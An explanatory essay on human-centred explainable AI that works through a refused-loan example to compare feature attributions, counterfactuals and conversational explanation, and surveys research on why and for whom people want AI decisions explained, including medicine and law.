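# Human-centred explainable AI: what explanations are for, and whether they matter most in medicine and law

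## How AI decisions are explained, and why attention turned to users

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that aims to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Human-centred explainable AI is the part of the field that starts from the person who receives the explanation, whom researchers call the explainee, and what that person wants to do with it. A doctor weighing a computer's diagnosis and an engineer looking for a fault in the same software may both ask why it produced a result, but they usually need different answers.

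These systems use a model, a mathematical rule that turns inputs into an output. The inputs, or features, are facts about a case, such as a patient's temperature or the brightness of each dot in a photograph. Specialists call any output a prediction, including a label on an X-ray or a credit score, even when it doesn't forecast anything. In machine learning, a program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit a large set of past examples, called the training data, so nobody has to write the rule by hand.

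A black box is a system that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives two reasons this happens. The rule may be too complicated for anyone to understand, as in deep neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of arithmetic. Or a company may own the rule and keep it secret, as with COMPAS, the software many US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Publishing the rule would end the secrecy but would not make a complicated rule easier to understand.

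Researchers often use transparency, interpretability and explainability interchangeably, and Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe the definitions as still unsettled. It helps to distinguish the three terms. Transparency is access to information about a system. A developer who publishes every number inside a neural network makes it transparent but no easier to follow. An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow directly how it reaches its output. Explainability is broader, because it requires only that people can get an account of a system's outputs that they understand, either from the model itself or from a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards.

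The usual reason for choosing a model that needs a second method to explain it is that complex models often predict more accurately on large datasets. Rudin disputes this for data with meaningful, well-organised variables, such as age or number of past offences, where she finds that simple models often do about as well.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all cases, and a local explanation concerns a single output. A bank's regulator might want a global explanation of the bank's lending model, while a rejected applicant wants a local one.

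### One refused loan, two explanations

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula and approves anyone who reaches 55:

score = 40 + 10 × monthly income in thousand euros − 8 × missed payments − 5 × recent moves

An applicant earns €2,500 a month, has missed one payment and has recently moved house. Her score is 40 + 25 − 8 − 5 = 52, and the bank refuses the loan. The formula is an interpretable model because anyone who has it can recalculate the score, but it is a black box to her if the bank keeps it secret.

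One way to explain the refusal is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it shifted the output from a starting point, often the average case. Suppose the average applicant earns €3,000 and has 0.5 missed payments and 0.4 recent moves, which makes a score of 40 + 30 − 4 − 2 = 64. For a formula that adds up weighted inputs, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give each input's attribution as its weight multiplied by the difference between this applicant's value and the average, assuming the inputs vary independently.

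| Input | Applicant | Average | Attribution | Change that would bring approval | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (thousand €) | 2.5 | 3 | 10 × (2.5 − 3) = −5 | €300 more | 55 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −8 × (1 − 0.5) = −4 | none missed | 60 |
| Recent moves | 1 | 0.4 | −5 × (1 − 0.4) = −3 | no move | 57 |

The attributions add up to −12, which is exactly the distance from the average score of 64 down to her 52.

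The last two columns give a different sort of explanation, a counterfactual, which identifies a change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their example is also a loan, which the bank refused at an annual income of £30,000 and would have granted at £45,000. The applicant in the table is three points short. An extra €300 a month adds three points, a clean payment record adds eight, and staying put adds five, so any one of these would have been enough.

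The two explanations rank the inputs differently. Income has the largest attribution, but clearing the missed payment would gain her the most points. The attribution compares her with the average applicant, who has half a missed payment, so it includes only half of the eight-point penalty. The counterfactual starts from her own score and removes the whole penalty. Someone who uses attributions to decide what to fix first can therefore choose wrongly, even when every number is correct.

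One difficulty with counterfactuals is that there are usually several for the same decision. Wachter and colleagues consider the ideal one to be the one that changes the inputs as little as possible, but finding it requires a common measure for euros, payments and house moves, and they leave the choice of measure open. They also point out that the smallest change may be of little use if the person cannot make it. The applicant might find another €300 a month, for example, but she cannot undo having moved. They suggest offering a varied set of counterfactuals, chosen with the person's circumstances in mind.

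### When nobody can read the formula

Anyone who has the bank's formula can work out both explanations with school arithmetic. A neural network has no such formula to read, so researchers have developed several other ways to explain its decisions.

Saliency maps are a common method for explaining decisions about images. They highlight the regions that most influenced the output. Some methods cover one patch of the image at a time and measure how much the output changes, while others calculate how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. The map shows where the influential regions are, but not what the network did with them.

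*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that works on any model that returns an output. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, such as a text with some words missing, and collects the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum of the input's features to these outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most. The weights in this sum are the explanation, and they hold only for inputs close to the original.

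SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from the model's average prediction, adds the applicant's actual inputs one at a time, and measures how far each one moves the prediction. The order can matter in a complex model, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. In practice, programs estimate that average because the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. For the loan formula, the order makes no difference, and SHAP gives the −5, −4 and −3 above.

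Explanation by similar cases does not use weights. The person sees the case next to examples from the training data and judges how similar they are. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* describes a tool of this type from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, which shows a chest X-ray beside example images with and without a collapsed lung so that a radiologist can see the basis for the software's decision.

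Post-hoc methods generally approximate the model they explain, so their faithfulness is in some doubt. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output.

### Explainable to whom?

These methods proved useful first to the people who build models. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it was right on 94% of the posts they had held back for testing. LIME showed that its predictions relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in about a fifth of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A developer who learns this can clean the data and retrain the model. It is much less clear what a refused borrower or a patient should do with a list of weighted words.

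According to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), early AI systems reasoned in logical steps and could print a trace of them. Users still did not get the understanding they needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. Machine learning then replaced these systems with models that performed better but had no readable steps to print. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues, and links its later popularity to a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military.

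DARPA drew up its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Its stated target was the end user, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a program's alerts to examine further. Eleven teams developed explainable systems, and a separate team studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha insisted that explanations be judged by how much they help people, which requires experiments with people rather than automatic measures of a model. By Turek's count, the programme's studies involved about 12,700 participants.

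Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, complained that most AI researchers were building explanations "for ourselves, rather than for the intended users". Their subtitle, *Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*, came from a book by the software designer Alan Cooper, who blamed awkward programs on programmers designing for people like themselves. To check their claim about AI researchers, Miller and his colleagues reviewed the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of the seventeen papers on the topic, four cited relevant social science and only one built a model on it. Four tested their explanations with data on human behaviour. Miller and his colleagues called this a light scan, and seventeen papers are too few to represent a whole field, but other researchers had compiled the list, so it was not chosen to support the complaint. They proposed borrowing from psychology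 and philosophy, where decades of work suggest, among other things, that people who ask "why?" usually mean "why this rather than that?" and want one or two causes, seldom all of them.

*Human-centered Explainable AI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2020) introduced the human-centred approach under that name and built it around the question "explainable to whom?" Ehsan and Riedl observed that the engineer of a self-driving car and its passenger may need different things from an explanation. In their case study, sixty people played *Frogger*, a video game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river, and gave a reason aloud for each move. The researchers used more than 2,000 of these reasons to train a network to put the moves of a game-playing program into words. One version of the network received only the small area around the frog that the playing program itself used, while the other received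 the whole screen. Viewers preferred the more detailed reasons when the context allowed, because these helped them form a stable picture of how the program behaved. But the whole-screen version could mention things that had played no part in the move, so viewers' preferences are weak evidence that an explanation is true. Ehsan and Riedl acknowledged that their method gave up an accurate view of the program's decision process in return for speed.

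Liao and Varshney proposed finding out what users ask before choosing an explanation method. Liao and her collaborators had interviewed 20 designers about 16 applications of machine learning and gathered more than 50 questions that users ask of such systems, sorted into nine groups. In the loan case, something like an attribution would answer "why did I get this result?", while a counterfactual would answer "what would get me a different one?" Several groups of questions are about things other than the inside of the model, such as how often the system is right and what data it learned from, and neither LIME nor SHAP provides that information.

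The approach now has its own workshop at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Beretta and Rinzivillo's workshop paper, *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026), discusses the psychology of people looking for information. Practice has changed more slowly. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) says that in most systems an explanation is still an object on a screen that the user can use or ignore, and calls for conversation instead.

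Most developers also do not routinely test their explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that pointed to tests with people. The researchers read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, had run such a test.

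That figure is probably too low. Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers, and their search terms included "user evaluation" and "user interview" but not "user study", a very common term. They argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a smaller review, found that about one in five of some 300 papers introducing new explanation methods had evaluated them with users. The share depends on which papers one counts, but on either count most methods are published without being tested on the people they are supposed to help. Some of the tests are also weak. Of the 128 papers Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many simply asked participants whether they found the output explainable.

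Writers on explainable AI have nonetheless been specific about who needs it. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a doctor who must decide whether to believe a diagnosis of flu. Rudin draws her main cases from healthcare and criminal justice. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, names six fields without ranking them: transportation, security, medicine, finance, law and the military. A common view is that explanations matter most in medicine and law, where a wrong decision can damage a person's health or take away their freedom. This view is right only if doctors, patients, judges and defendants need explanations more than refused borrowers or passengers in self-driving cars do, and if the explanations they get help them.

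## Explanation as something given and as a process people can follow

Whether an explanation helps a patient or a defendant depends partly on what counts as an explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed work from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found that the word has three meanings. It can mean the process of working out what caused an event and picking the causes that matter. It can mean the product of that process, such as a sentence or a chart. It can also mean an exchange in which one person conveys the causes to another until that person understands them.

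The refused loan involves all three senses of explanation. A bank employee goes through the applicant's figures and finds out why she lost points, which is explanation as thinking. The letter he writes is the product. If she telephones about the letter and he answers her questions until she understands what happened, their conversation is the exchange.

Most software provides only the product, and Miller argues that displaying causes is not the same as giving an explanation. Users may be able to build an explanation from the display, but they have to do it themselves. On his account, the applicant's three attributions of −5, −4 and −3 are only material for an explanation.

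### What people expect when they ask why

In the question "why this rather than that?", philosophers call the "that" the foil, and the right answer changes with it. Suppose the applicant, with her 52 points, compares herself with three people whom the bank would approve:

| Her question | Figures of the other case | Score | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why me and not my neighbour? | €2,500, one missed payment, no move | 57 | the move |
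| Why me and not my sister? | €2,500, no missed payment, one move | 60 | the missed payment |
| Why now and not last year? | €3,000, one missed payment, one move | 57 | the drop in income |

The formula and her figures are the same in every row, but each question has a different answer. The attributions cannot show which answer she needs. Their foil is the average applicant, so they explain why she scored 52 points and not 64, which she is unlikely to have asked.

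Software therefore has to identify what the user is comparing her case with. It can prompt her for this comparison, or use the normal case, which Miller suggests as a fallback. Some philosophers doubt that people always have such a comparison, or foil, in mind. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, think that people sometimes ask why out of curiosity, and that a fuller causal story is then the better answer.

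When people narrow the causes down, they tend to pick unusual ones. A full list of causes for the refusal would include the bank's choice of 55 as the pass mark, the 40 points everyone starts with, and the fact that she applied. An employee would leave these out because they are the same for every applicant. People explained the Challenger space shuttle explosion by a faulty seal rather than the oxygen in the air, although they were more certain of the oxygen.

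Extra detail can make an explanation less useful. In one of the experiments Miller reviews, Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from the hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Adding irrelevant facts about him made the predictions less extreme in both cases, apparently because participants assumed that the researchers would mention only things that mattered. The effect disappeared in a later experiment, when the researchers said that they had chosen the facts at random. An explanation that lists twenty features might weaken the influence of the two important ones in the same way.

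But leaving out causes can make an explanation less informative. Kulesza and colleagues, also in Miller's review, gave people explanations of song recommendations, varying how accurate the explanations were and how many of the causes they covered. People understood the recommender best when the explanations were accurate and complete, although these took more effort to use.

People find causes more satisfying than statistics. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam learns little from hearing that most of the class got about the same. If the bank told the applicant that people with her record default more often, she would still want to know what moving house has to do with repaying a loan. The bank may not know. If a program fitted the formula to past loans, the formula penalises moving because people who had moved repaid less often, but it doesn't show why they did.

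People's preference for simple explanations can also mislead them. Lombrozo gave participants a patient's symptoms and asked them to choose between one disease that explained all the symptoms and a combination of several diseases. Many preferred the single disease even when she supplied figures that made the combination more likely, and they chose the combination only when it was much more likely.

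Miller also finds that explanations are social, because people fit them to what they think the listener already knows. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. Participants chose causes they believed their listener had not heard about, so their explanations differed depending on whether the listener knew George's background or the circumstances of the fight. The loan applicant knows that she missed a payment and can guess that it counted against her. She probably does not know that moving house also counted against her, so a considerate employee would mention it.

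Most of this evidence comes from people explaining things to other people. Miller applies it to machines because, he argues, people attribute human traits to machines and will therefore expect human explanations from them. This prediction is plausible, but researchers still have to test it on users.

### Three ways to follow a decision

People who ask for a decision they can follow may want to retrace the steps that produced it, to read an argument that it was right, or to ask questions until they are satisfied. A system can offer any one of these without the other two.

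If the bank publishes its formula, the applicant can recalculate her 52 points and retrace the decision exactly. But she still hasn't been given a reason why a move should take five points off her score, and she can't ask a formula questions. She would be worse off with a complicated formula, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that merely handing over such a formula is not an explanation.

Now suppose a neural network refused the loan and an employee wrote the letter afterwards. He explains that the applicant's rent leaves too little for the instalments and that the bank's rules forbid such loans. This may be a sound argument for refusing her, but the network's decision may have depended on something else. His letter gives a justification, meaning reasons that show a decision to be right or lawful, whether or not they caused it. Courts also expect judges to give justifications.

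The same sentence can be used as an explanation or as an argument. Miller borrows an example from Antaki and Leudar: "The water is hot because the central heating is on." For someone with a hand under the tap, this explains why the water is hot, but for someone who doubts that there is any hot water, it is an argument that there is.

A chat program could also answer every question the applicant asks with made-up answers. She might end the conversation satisfied without having retraced the decision or heard a sound argument for it. People can feel they understand something when they do not, so the philosopher Douglas Walton proposed that an explainer finish by testing whether the explainee has understood. The employee might ask the applicant what her score would be without the missed payment. If she works out that it would be 60, she has understood at least that part of the formula.

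A machine-checked mathematical proof is a hard case because it can make people sure of a result they don't understand. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used computers to settle a puzzle about whole numbers. The task is to colour every number from 1 up to some limit red or blue so that no three numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. They showed that this is possible up to 7,824 and impossible once 7,825 is included. Their proof of the impossibility filled about 200 terabytes, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and a program checked it.

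Each step of the proof is simple logic. A person can retrace any small part of it, but never the whole. Reading more would not help much, because the steps rule out one group of colourings after another without showing why the limit falls at 7,825. Mathematicians can still be certain of the result, because the claim is exact and the checking program is simple enough for them to inspect.

Someone who only needs to know that a result is right therefore doesn't need to understand it, as long as there is a reliable way to check it. The bank has no comparable check on its refusals, because it could only find out whether the applicant would have repaid by lending her the money.

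### Explaining as a conversation

Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, treats the question and the answer as a single unit, because the same words can express different questions. He gives the example of why the United States dropped the atomic bomb on Japan. If the foil, or implied alternative, is defeating Japan by conventional means, his answer is the number of lives that would have been lost in an island-by-island campaign. If the foil is bombing North Korea in 1951, his answer is that in 1945 the United States did not have to fear nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies. The fact that the United States and Japan were at war does not answer the first question, because they would also have been at war if the United States had used only conventional weapons.

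Hilton adds that explanations have to follow the rules of conversation, which he takes from the philosopher Paul Grice. A speaker should say things that are informative, relevant, clear and probably true. The statement that the applicant scored less than 55 is true and relevant, but it is hardly informative if she has already read it in the letter.

The philosopher Peter Achinstein regards explaining as an act that, like promising, depends on the speaker's intention. In his view, to explain something is to answer a question with the intention of making the matter understandable, by getting the listener to know that the answer is correct. A person who recites the right answer without caring whether anyone understands it is therefore not explaining.

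An intention is hard to program, so *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021) replaces it with answering questions that users probably have but have not asked. A lecturer does the same when she opens with an overview for students who do not yet know enough to ask anything.

One study, with more than 60 participants, compared three tools for explaining a credit approval system and a heart disease predictor. The simplest tool showed all its information at once. The second answered "how" and "why" questions that the designers had anticipated, and the third covered more kinds of anticipated question and let users type their own. Answering a wider range of questions made the explanations more effective, and the difference was statistically significant. But the simplest tool was also the only non-interactive one, so the study is better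 evidence for letting people explore an explanation than for Achinstein's theory in particular.

These accounts mostly assume that the explainee arrives with a question. Often, though, the question takes shape only as the two people talk, and they build the explanation together. The explainer watches for signs of confusion and helps the explainee with steps slightly beyond what she can manage alone. The explainee directs the conversation through what she asks, doubts or passes over. The loan applicant might begin by asking why the bank refused her, learn that her recent move counted against her, and then ask how long a move counts as recent. She could not have asked that at the start, because she did not know that moving mattered.

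Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2021), in *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining*, compare someone seeking an explanation to an investigator who has hundreds of hours of video from a camera outside a bank and needs three seconds of it. The three seconds he needs depend on whether he is looking for a robber, an accomplice or a witness, which he may learn only during the investigation. They conclude that no fixed explanation of a complex system can serve everybody, because a short one omits what some people need and a complete one makes it hard to find. A designer interviewed by Liao for *Questioning the AI* (2020) had seen users' questions go "from broad to ultra-specific" once they trusted a system.

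### Whether a good explanation has to be true

If the right explanation depends on who is asking and why, a good explanation might be defined as one that is useful to that person. Philosophers call this a pragmatic theory of explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) contrasts it with theories that define an explanation as the correct answer to a question, whoever hears it. Under a pragmatic theory, a correct answer is not a good explanation if its audience cannot understand it.

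Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, apply this view to medical AI. They argue that explainability depends on the context, the audience and the purpose, so developers cannot measure and maximise it as a single property. The philosopher Andrés Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, treats understanding as the goal and relaxes the demand that everything in an explanation be true. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, turn the approach into questions for designers about who needs an explanation, what that person needs explained and how to deliver it.

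The worry is that this permits pleasing falsehoods. Miller himself writes that if an explanation is meant to win a user's trust, persuading her that the decision was correct could sometimes matter more than telling her its true cause. *iLLuMinaTE* (2024), which proposes using language models to give students feedback, makes the same point and accepts that even manipulation could then matter more than truth. For example, the bank could falsely tell the applicant that it has used up its lending budget for the quarter, because that explanation is simple and relevant and spares her feelings.

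A pragmatist can reply that this story serves the bank's purpose and not hers. She wants a loan, but she will apply again next quarter with the same record and get the same 52 points, so the explanation was bad for her purpose. Hilton and Achinstein avoid the problem differently, by requiring an explanation to be true as well as useful.

The reply still allows explanations that are only roughly true. Liao and Varshney argue that someone who wants to diagnose a fault precisely may need the whole chain of causes, while someone who wants to predict what a system will do next can often use approximate rules, which are easier to understand. She can then check the rules to some extent by seeing whether her predictions are right. Liao and Varshney add that developers have a duty to tell people about the limits of such approximations.

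The reply doesn't rule out every false explanation. A person may want only reassurance, and a false story can provide it. An applicant who never applies again will never discover that the story about the lending budget was made up. To rule out these cases, the pragmatist has to add a moral rule against deceiving people to the theory.

### Programs that answer questions

MYCIN, a program developed in the 1970s by Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford University, let doctors question its reasoning. It advised on the treatment of serious bacterial infections by applying several hundred if-then rules and asking the doctor for the facts it needed. Instead of answering, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule MYCIN was trying to apply and the conclusion that rule would support. Typing WHY again showed what that conclusion was needed for. Typing HOW listed the rules that had led to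 a conclusion.

These answers were faithful because they showed the rules the program had used. A doctor could use them to retrace the reasoning, but they often did not justify it. One rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The drug stains developing teeth, but the rule did not include this, so a doctor could not learn it by typing WHY. A doctor deciding whether to make an exception for a very sick child had to know the reason already.

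*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that lets users ask questions about a model in ordinary English. A language model translates each question into a command in a small formal language. The program runs the command on the model the user is asking about and puts the result into a prewritten sentence.

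In their example, the user asks about a model that predicts diabetes for 53.2% of patients over thirty. When the user asks what would happen if those patients' body mass index rose by ten, the program recalculates the figure as 69.9%. The user can then ask which features matter more than body mass index "for these people", and the program keeps track of which patients that means. To answer questions about the importance of features, it ranks them using SHAP and several settings of LIME, slightly alters the top features in each ranking, and uses the ranking whose top features change the prediction most.

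The language model only translates the question, so it can't make up an answer. Sovrano and Vitali would hesitate to call this explaining because, as they read Achinstein, explaining requires an intention that filling in a template lacks. But the template protects the user from invented reasons. The translation is less reliable. The best translator produced exactly the right command for between 64% and 77% of the questions across three test sets. Newer language models would probably do better, but any mistranslation can give the user a correct answer to a question she did not ask.

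Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard of charts and tables that users click through. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without experience of machine learning, and 13 people trained in the subject. Each had five multiple-choice questions about the diabetes model to answer with each tool. The healthcare workers attempted 86% of the questions with TalkToModel and got 92% of those right. With the dashboard, they attempted 75% and got 66% of those right. If the questions they gave up on are counted as wrong, they got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. Across both groups, the median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

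These differences are large, but people mostly had to look something up, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that required them to find the right tab and sort a list. The study shows that people find facts about a model faster and more reliably through conversation, but it did not test whether they could then tell a good prediction from a bad one.

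Current language models can write the whole answer themselves. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, although as single texts without follow-up questions. The explanations were for the verdicts of a program that detects fake product reviews. The researchers first interviewed ten people about how they judge reviews, and found that people look for things such as first-hand detail, a coherent story and believable emotion. They then instructed a language model to explain the verdicts in those terms. In a comparison with 166 participants, people found the written explanations easier to understand, more satisfying, more persuasive and more helpful for deciding than the usual display, which highlights the words that most influenced the program. They also trusted the written explanations more.

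These measures all record how an explanation seemed to people. The language model wrote about signs that people already believed in, while the detector may have relied on others. An explanation could therefore do well on all of them and still be wrong about why the detector flagged a review. Naveed and colleagues themselves warn that free text can persuade people too much without helping them understand. Letting users ask follow-up questions would not correct wrong explanations unless the system ran the detector again to produce its answers, as TalkToModel does with its models.

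## Why people ask for explanations

An explanation that serves one purpose may be useless for another. *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018) gave four reasons for explaining AI, which *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) lists as justification, control, improvement and discovery. A bank might want to justify refusing loans to customers and inspectors, notice when its scoring model goes wrong, make the model more accurate, or learn something new about borrowers. These purposes are mostly the bank's own, and the refused applicant is included only as someone to whom the bank justifies itself.

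According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), people who build a system ask whether it works as intended and complies with equality law, while a person subject to its decisions may ask "Am I being treated fairly?" or what to do differently next time. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) name six purposes of explanations: clarity, compliance, confidence, consent and control, challenge, and continual improvement. They based the list on their experience working with developers, companies and regulators, and would like further studies to confirm it.

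### Eight purposes

Together, these accounts give eight purposes that require different information. People who use AI to make decisions often want to check a single output before acting on it. The designers interviewed for *Questioning the AI* reported that such users most often want an explanation as further evidence about the case in front of them. One designer had worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users need to know why a particular delivery is likely to be late while they still have time to act, because they can do nothing about bad weather but may be able to solve a smaller problem with a quick phone call.

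Developers, regulators and accident investigators ask for explanations to find faults. They need a faithful explanation, because a plausible but wrong one would send them looking in the wrong place. McDermid and colleagues compare two neural networks that predict whether an intensive care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the hour. Both were right about 87% of the time. A feature attribution method showed that age and gender had almost no importance in one network and more in the other. The first network also relied more on things a clinician would consider, such as how deeply the patient breathes. The accuracy figures could not have revealed these differences. The attributions don't settle which network is fairer, since a model that ignores gender can still treat men and women unequally, but a regulator can use them to decide what to ask about.

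Other people want to learn, either about the system or about the world. Clinicians whose software extracted information from their notes wanted to know how it did this so that they could adapt how they wrote the notes. Users of a tool for analysing natural resources found similar examples helpful because they gave clues about when something had formed. For learning about the world, an explanation that is faithful to the model is not enough, because if the model has learned a coincidence, the explanation would still mislead a scientist.

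People who use a system repeatedly must decide how far to trust it. If they trust it too little, they check its output needlessly, and if they trust it too much, they miss errors. They need to know how often the system is wrong and in which kinds of case. A designer of a medical imaging product wanted its users to hear that "we know this fails in this way". *Questioning the AI* reports that product teams often worry more about users trusting a system too little than too much. These teams therefore want explanations to raise trust, but that helps only if the system is reliable enough to justify more trust.

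The loan applicant may simply want a different outcome next time. For that she needs a counterfactual explanation that names a change she can make. However, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* that job applicants who learn how a selection test works may be able to game it, in which case it no longer picks suitable people.

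To contest the refusal, she has to show that the bank used a wrong figure, broke a rule or treated her unfairly, and advice on scoring better next year won't help her do that. McDermid and colleagues think a local explanation, given after the decision, suits this purpose. They add that her lawyer might also want a global explanation, to see whether the model is systematically biased.

After a harmful mistake, courts, insurers and accident investigators want to know who is responsible. An explanation of the model answers only part of that question, because people chose the training data and accepted the trained model. Investigators therefore also need a record of what those people decided and why.

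People may also want reasons for a decision because they think they are owed them. McDermid and colleagues regard the purposes on their list as broadly ethical, since they concern what people and organisations owe one another. An applicant who can neither change nor contest a refusal may still feel wronged if nobody tells her why. She wants a justification, preferably from someone who takes responsibility for the decision, and explanation methods do not provide one.

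### Who has these purposes

Langer and colleagues sort the people concerned into five classes and give two typical interests for each.

| Class | Examples | Typical interests | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | doctors, judges, loan officers | a usable system; the right amount of trust in it | the employee who sees the score |
| Developers | designers, programmers | checking that the system works as intended; better performance | the team that built the formula |
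| Affected parties | patients, defendants, job applicants | fairness; ethical treatment | the applicant |
| Deployers | hospital managers | acceptance by users; compliance with the law | the bank's management |
| Regulators | politicians, lawyers, ethicists | trustworthy systems; someone to hold accountable | the financial supervisor |

A person's role does not determine why she wants an explanation. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) discusses a proposal by Suresh and others to describe people by their knowledge and goals, since someone in any role may want to check a model for bias. One person can also have two roles. For example, a driver uses her car's software and is also affected when it fails.

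Langer and colleagues collected 29 such interests from more than 100 publications, but most of those publications only asserted that explanations would serve the interest. The most common interest is trust. More than sixty sources claimed, without testing, that explainability research could help people trust systems appropriately. Of the eleven that tested the claim, two found support for it, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. Where a publication did not specify whose interest it was, Langer and colleagues decided for themselves, mostly by common sense. The catalogue is therefore good evidence of what researchers believe people want, but much weaker evidence of what people actually want.

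### From a method to a satisfied person

Langer and colleagues also describe how an explanation is supposed to serve someone's interest. A method such as SHAP produces information, the person works through it to understand the system better, and that understanding serves her interest. The context affects both how much she understands and how much understanding helps her. If her interest remains unsatisfied, developers can trace these steps back to find out which one failed.

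Suppose the applicant wants to know what would get her the loan, but the bank runs SHAP and sends her the attributions. That is the wrong information for her purpose, so the bank needs a different method rather than clearer wording.

If the bank uses a counterfactual method instead, it will have the right information but may present it in a form she cannot follow. Langer and colleagues find that often only developers and other experts can interpret the output of explanation methods. Time pressure, stress and a lack of background knowledge also reduce how much people understand, and technical detail that helps an experienced developer can confuse a beginner.

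The applicant may also understand the explanation and remain dissatisfied, because she thinks it unfair that the formula takes off five points for a recent move. Langer and colleagues would call her interest in fairness epistemically satisfied once she can tell whether the formula is fair, and substantially satisfied only if it is fair. If she already understands enough to judge, further explanation cannot help her, and the bank would have to change the formula to satisfy her.

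Better understanding can also work against someone else's interests. Users who learn where a system fails may trust it less. In an earlier experiment by Langer and others, extra information about an automated system for selecting staff made it seem more transparent but reduced people's acceptance of it. That result would suit a regulator who wanted transparency better than the company that had bought the system and wanted people to accept it.

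People want to understand a decision more when money, relationships, or moral or legal rights are at stake, and when the outcome is unfavourable. A loan applicant, for example, has little reason to ask about the bank's formula if the loan is approved. In a study by Kizilcec that Langer and colleagues cite, information explaining a system affected people's judgements of its fairness only when the outcome had violated their expectations.

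The model can help developers find the source of a person's dissatisfaction because they can test understanding separately from satisfaction. If the applicant can predict scores correctly but is still dissatisfied, the problem is probably the system rather than the explanation. So far the model is conceptual, and Langer and colleagues illustrate it with hypothetical cases. Its most doubtful assumption is that people's interests are generally served through understanding. A loan officer may come to rely on a score after years of seeing it proved right, without understanding it any better than she did at first, unless knowing its record counts as understanding it.

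### What people ask for

The best-known early evidence comes from *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981), a survey of 146 physicians about computer programs that advise on diagnosis and treatment. Shortliffe had helped to build one such program, MYCIN, a few years earlier. Of the physicians, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were Stanford medical faculty or affiliated doctors who practised nearby. They rated 15 statements about what such a program should be able to do, from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

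A program's ability to explain its advice ranked first, with an average rating of 1.42, ahead of being portable and available at any time, with 1.14. Never making an error in planning treatment averaged −0.25, and never making an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45. When half of the course participants answered again afterwards, they had become more demanding overall but ranked the statements in the same order of importance.

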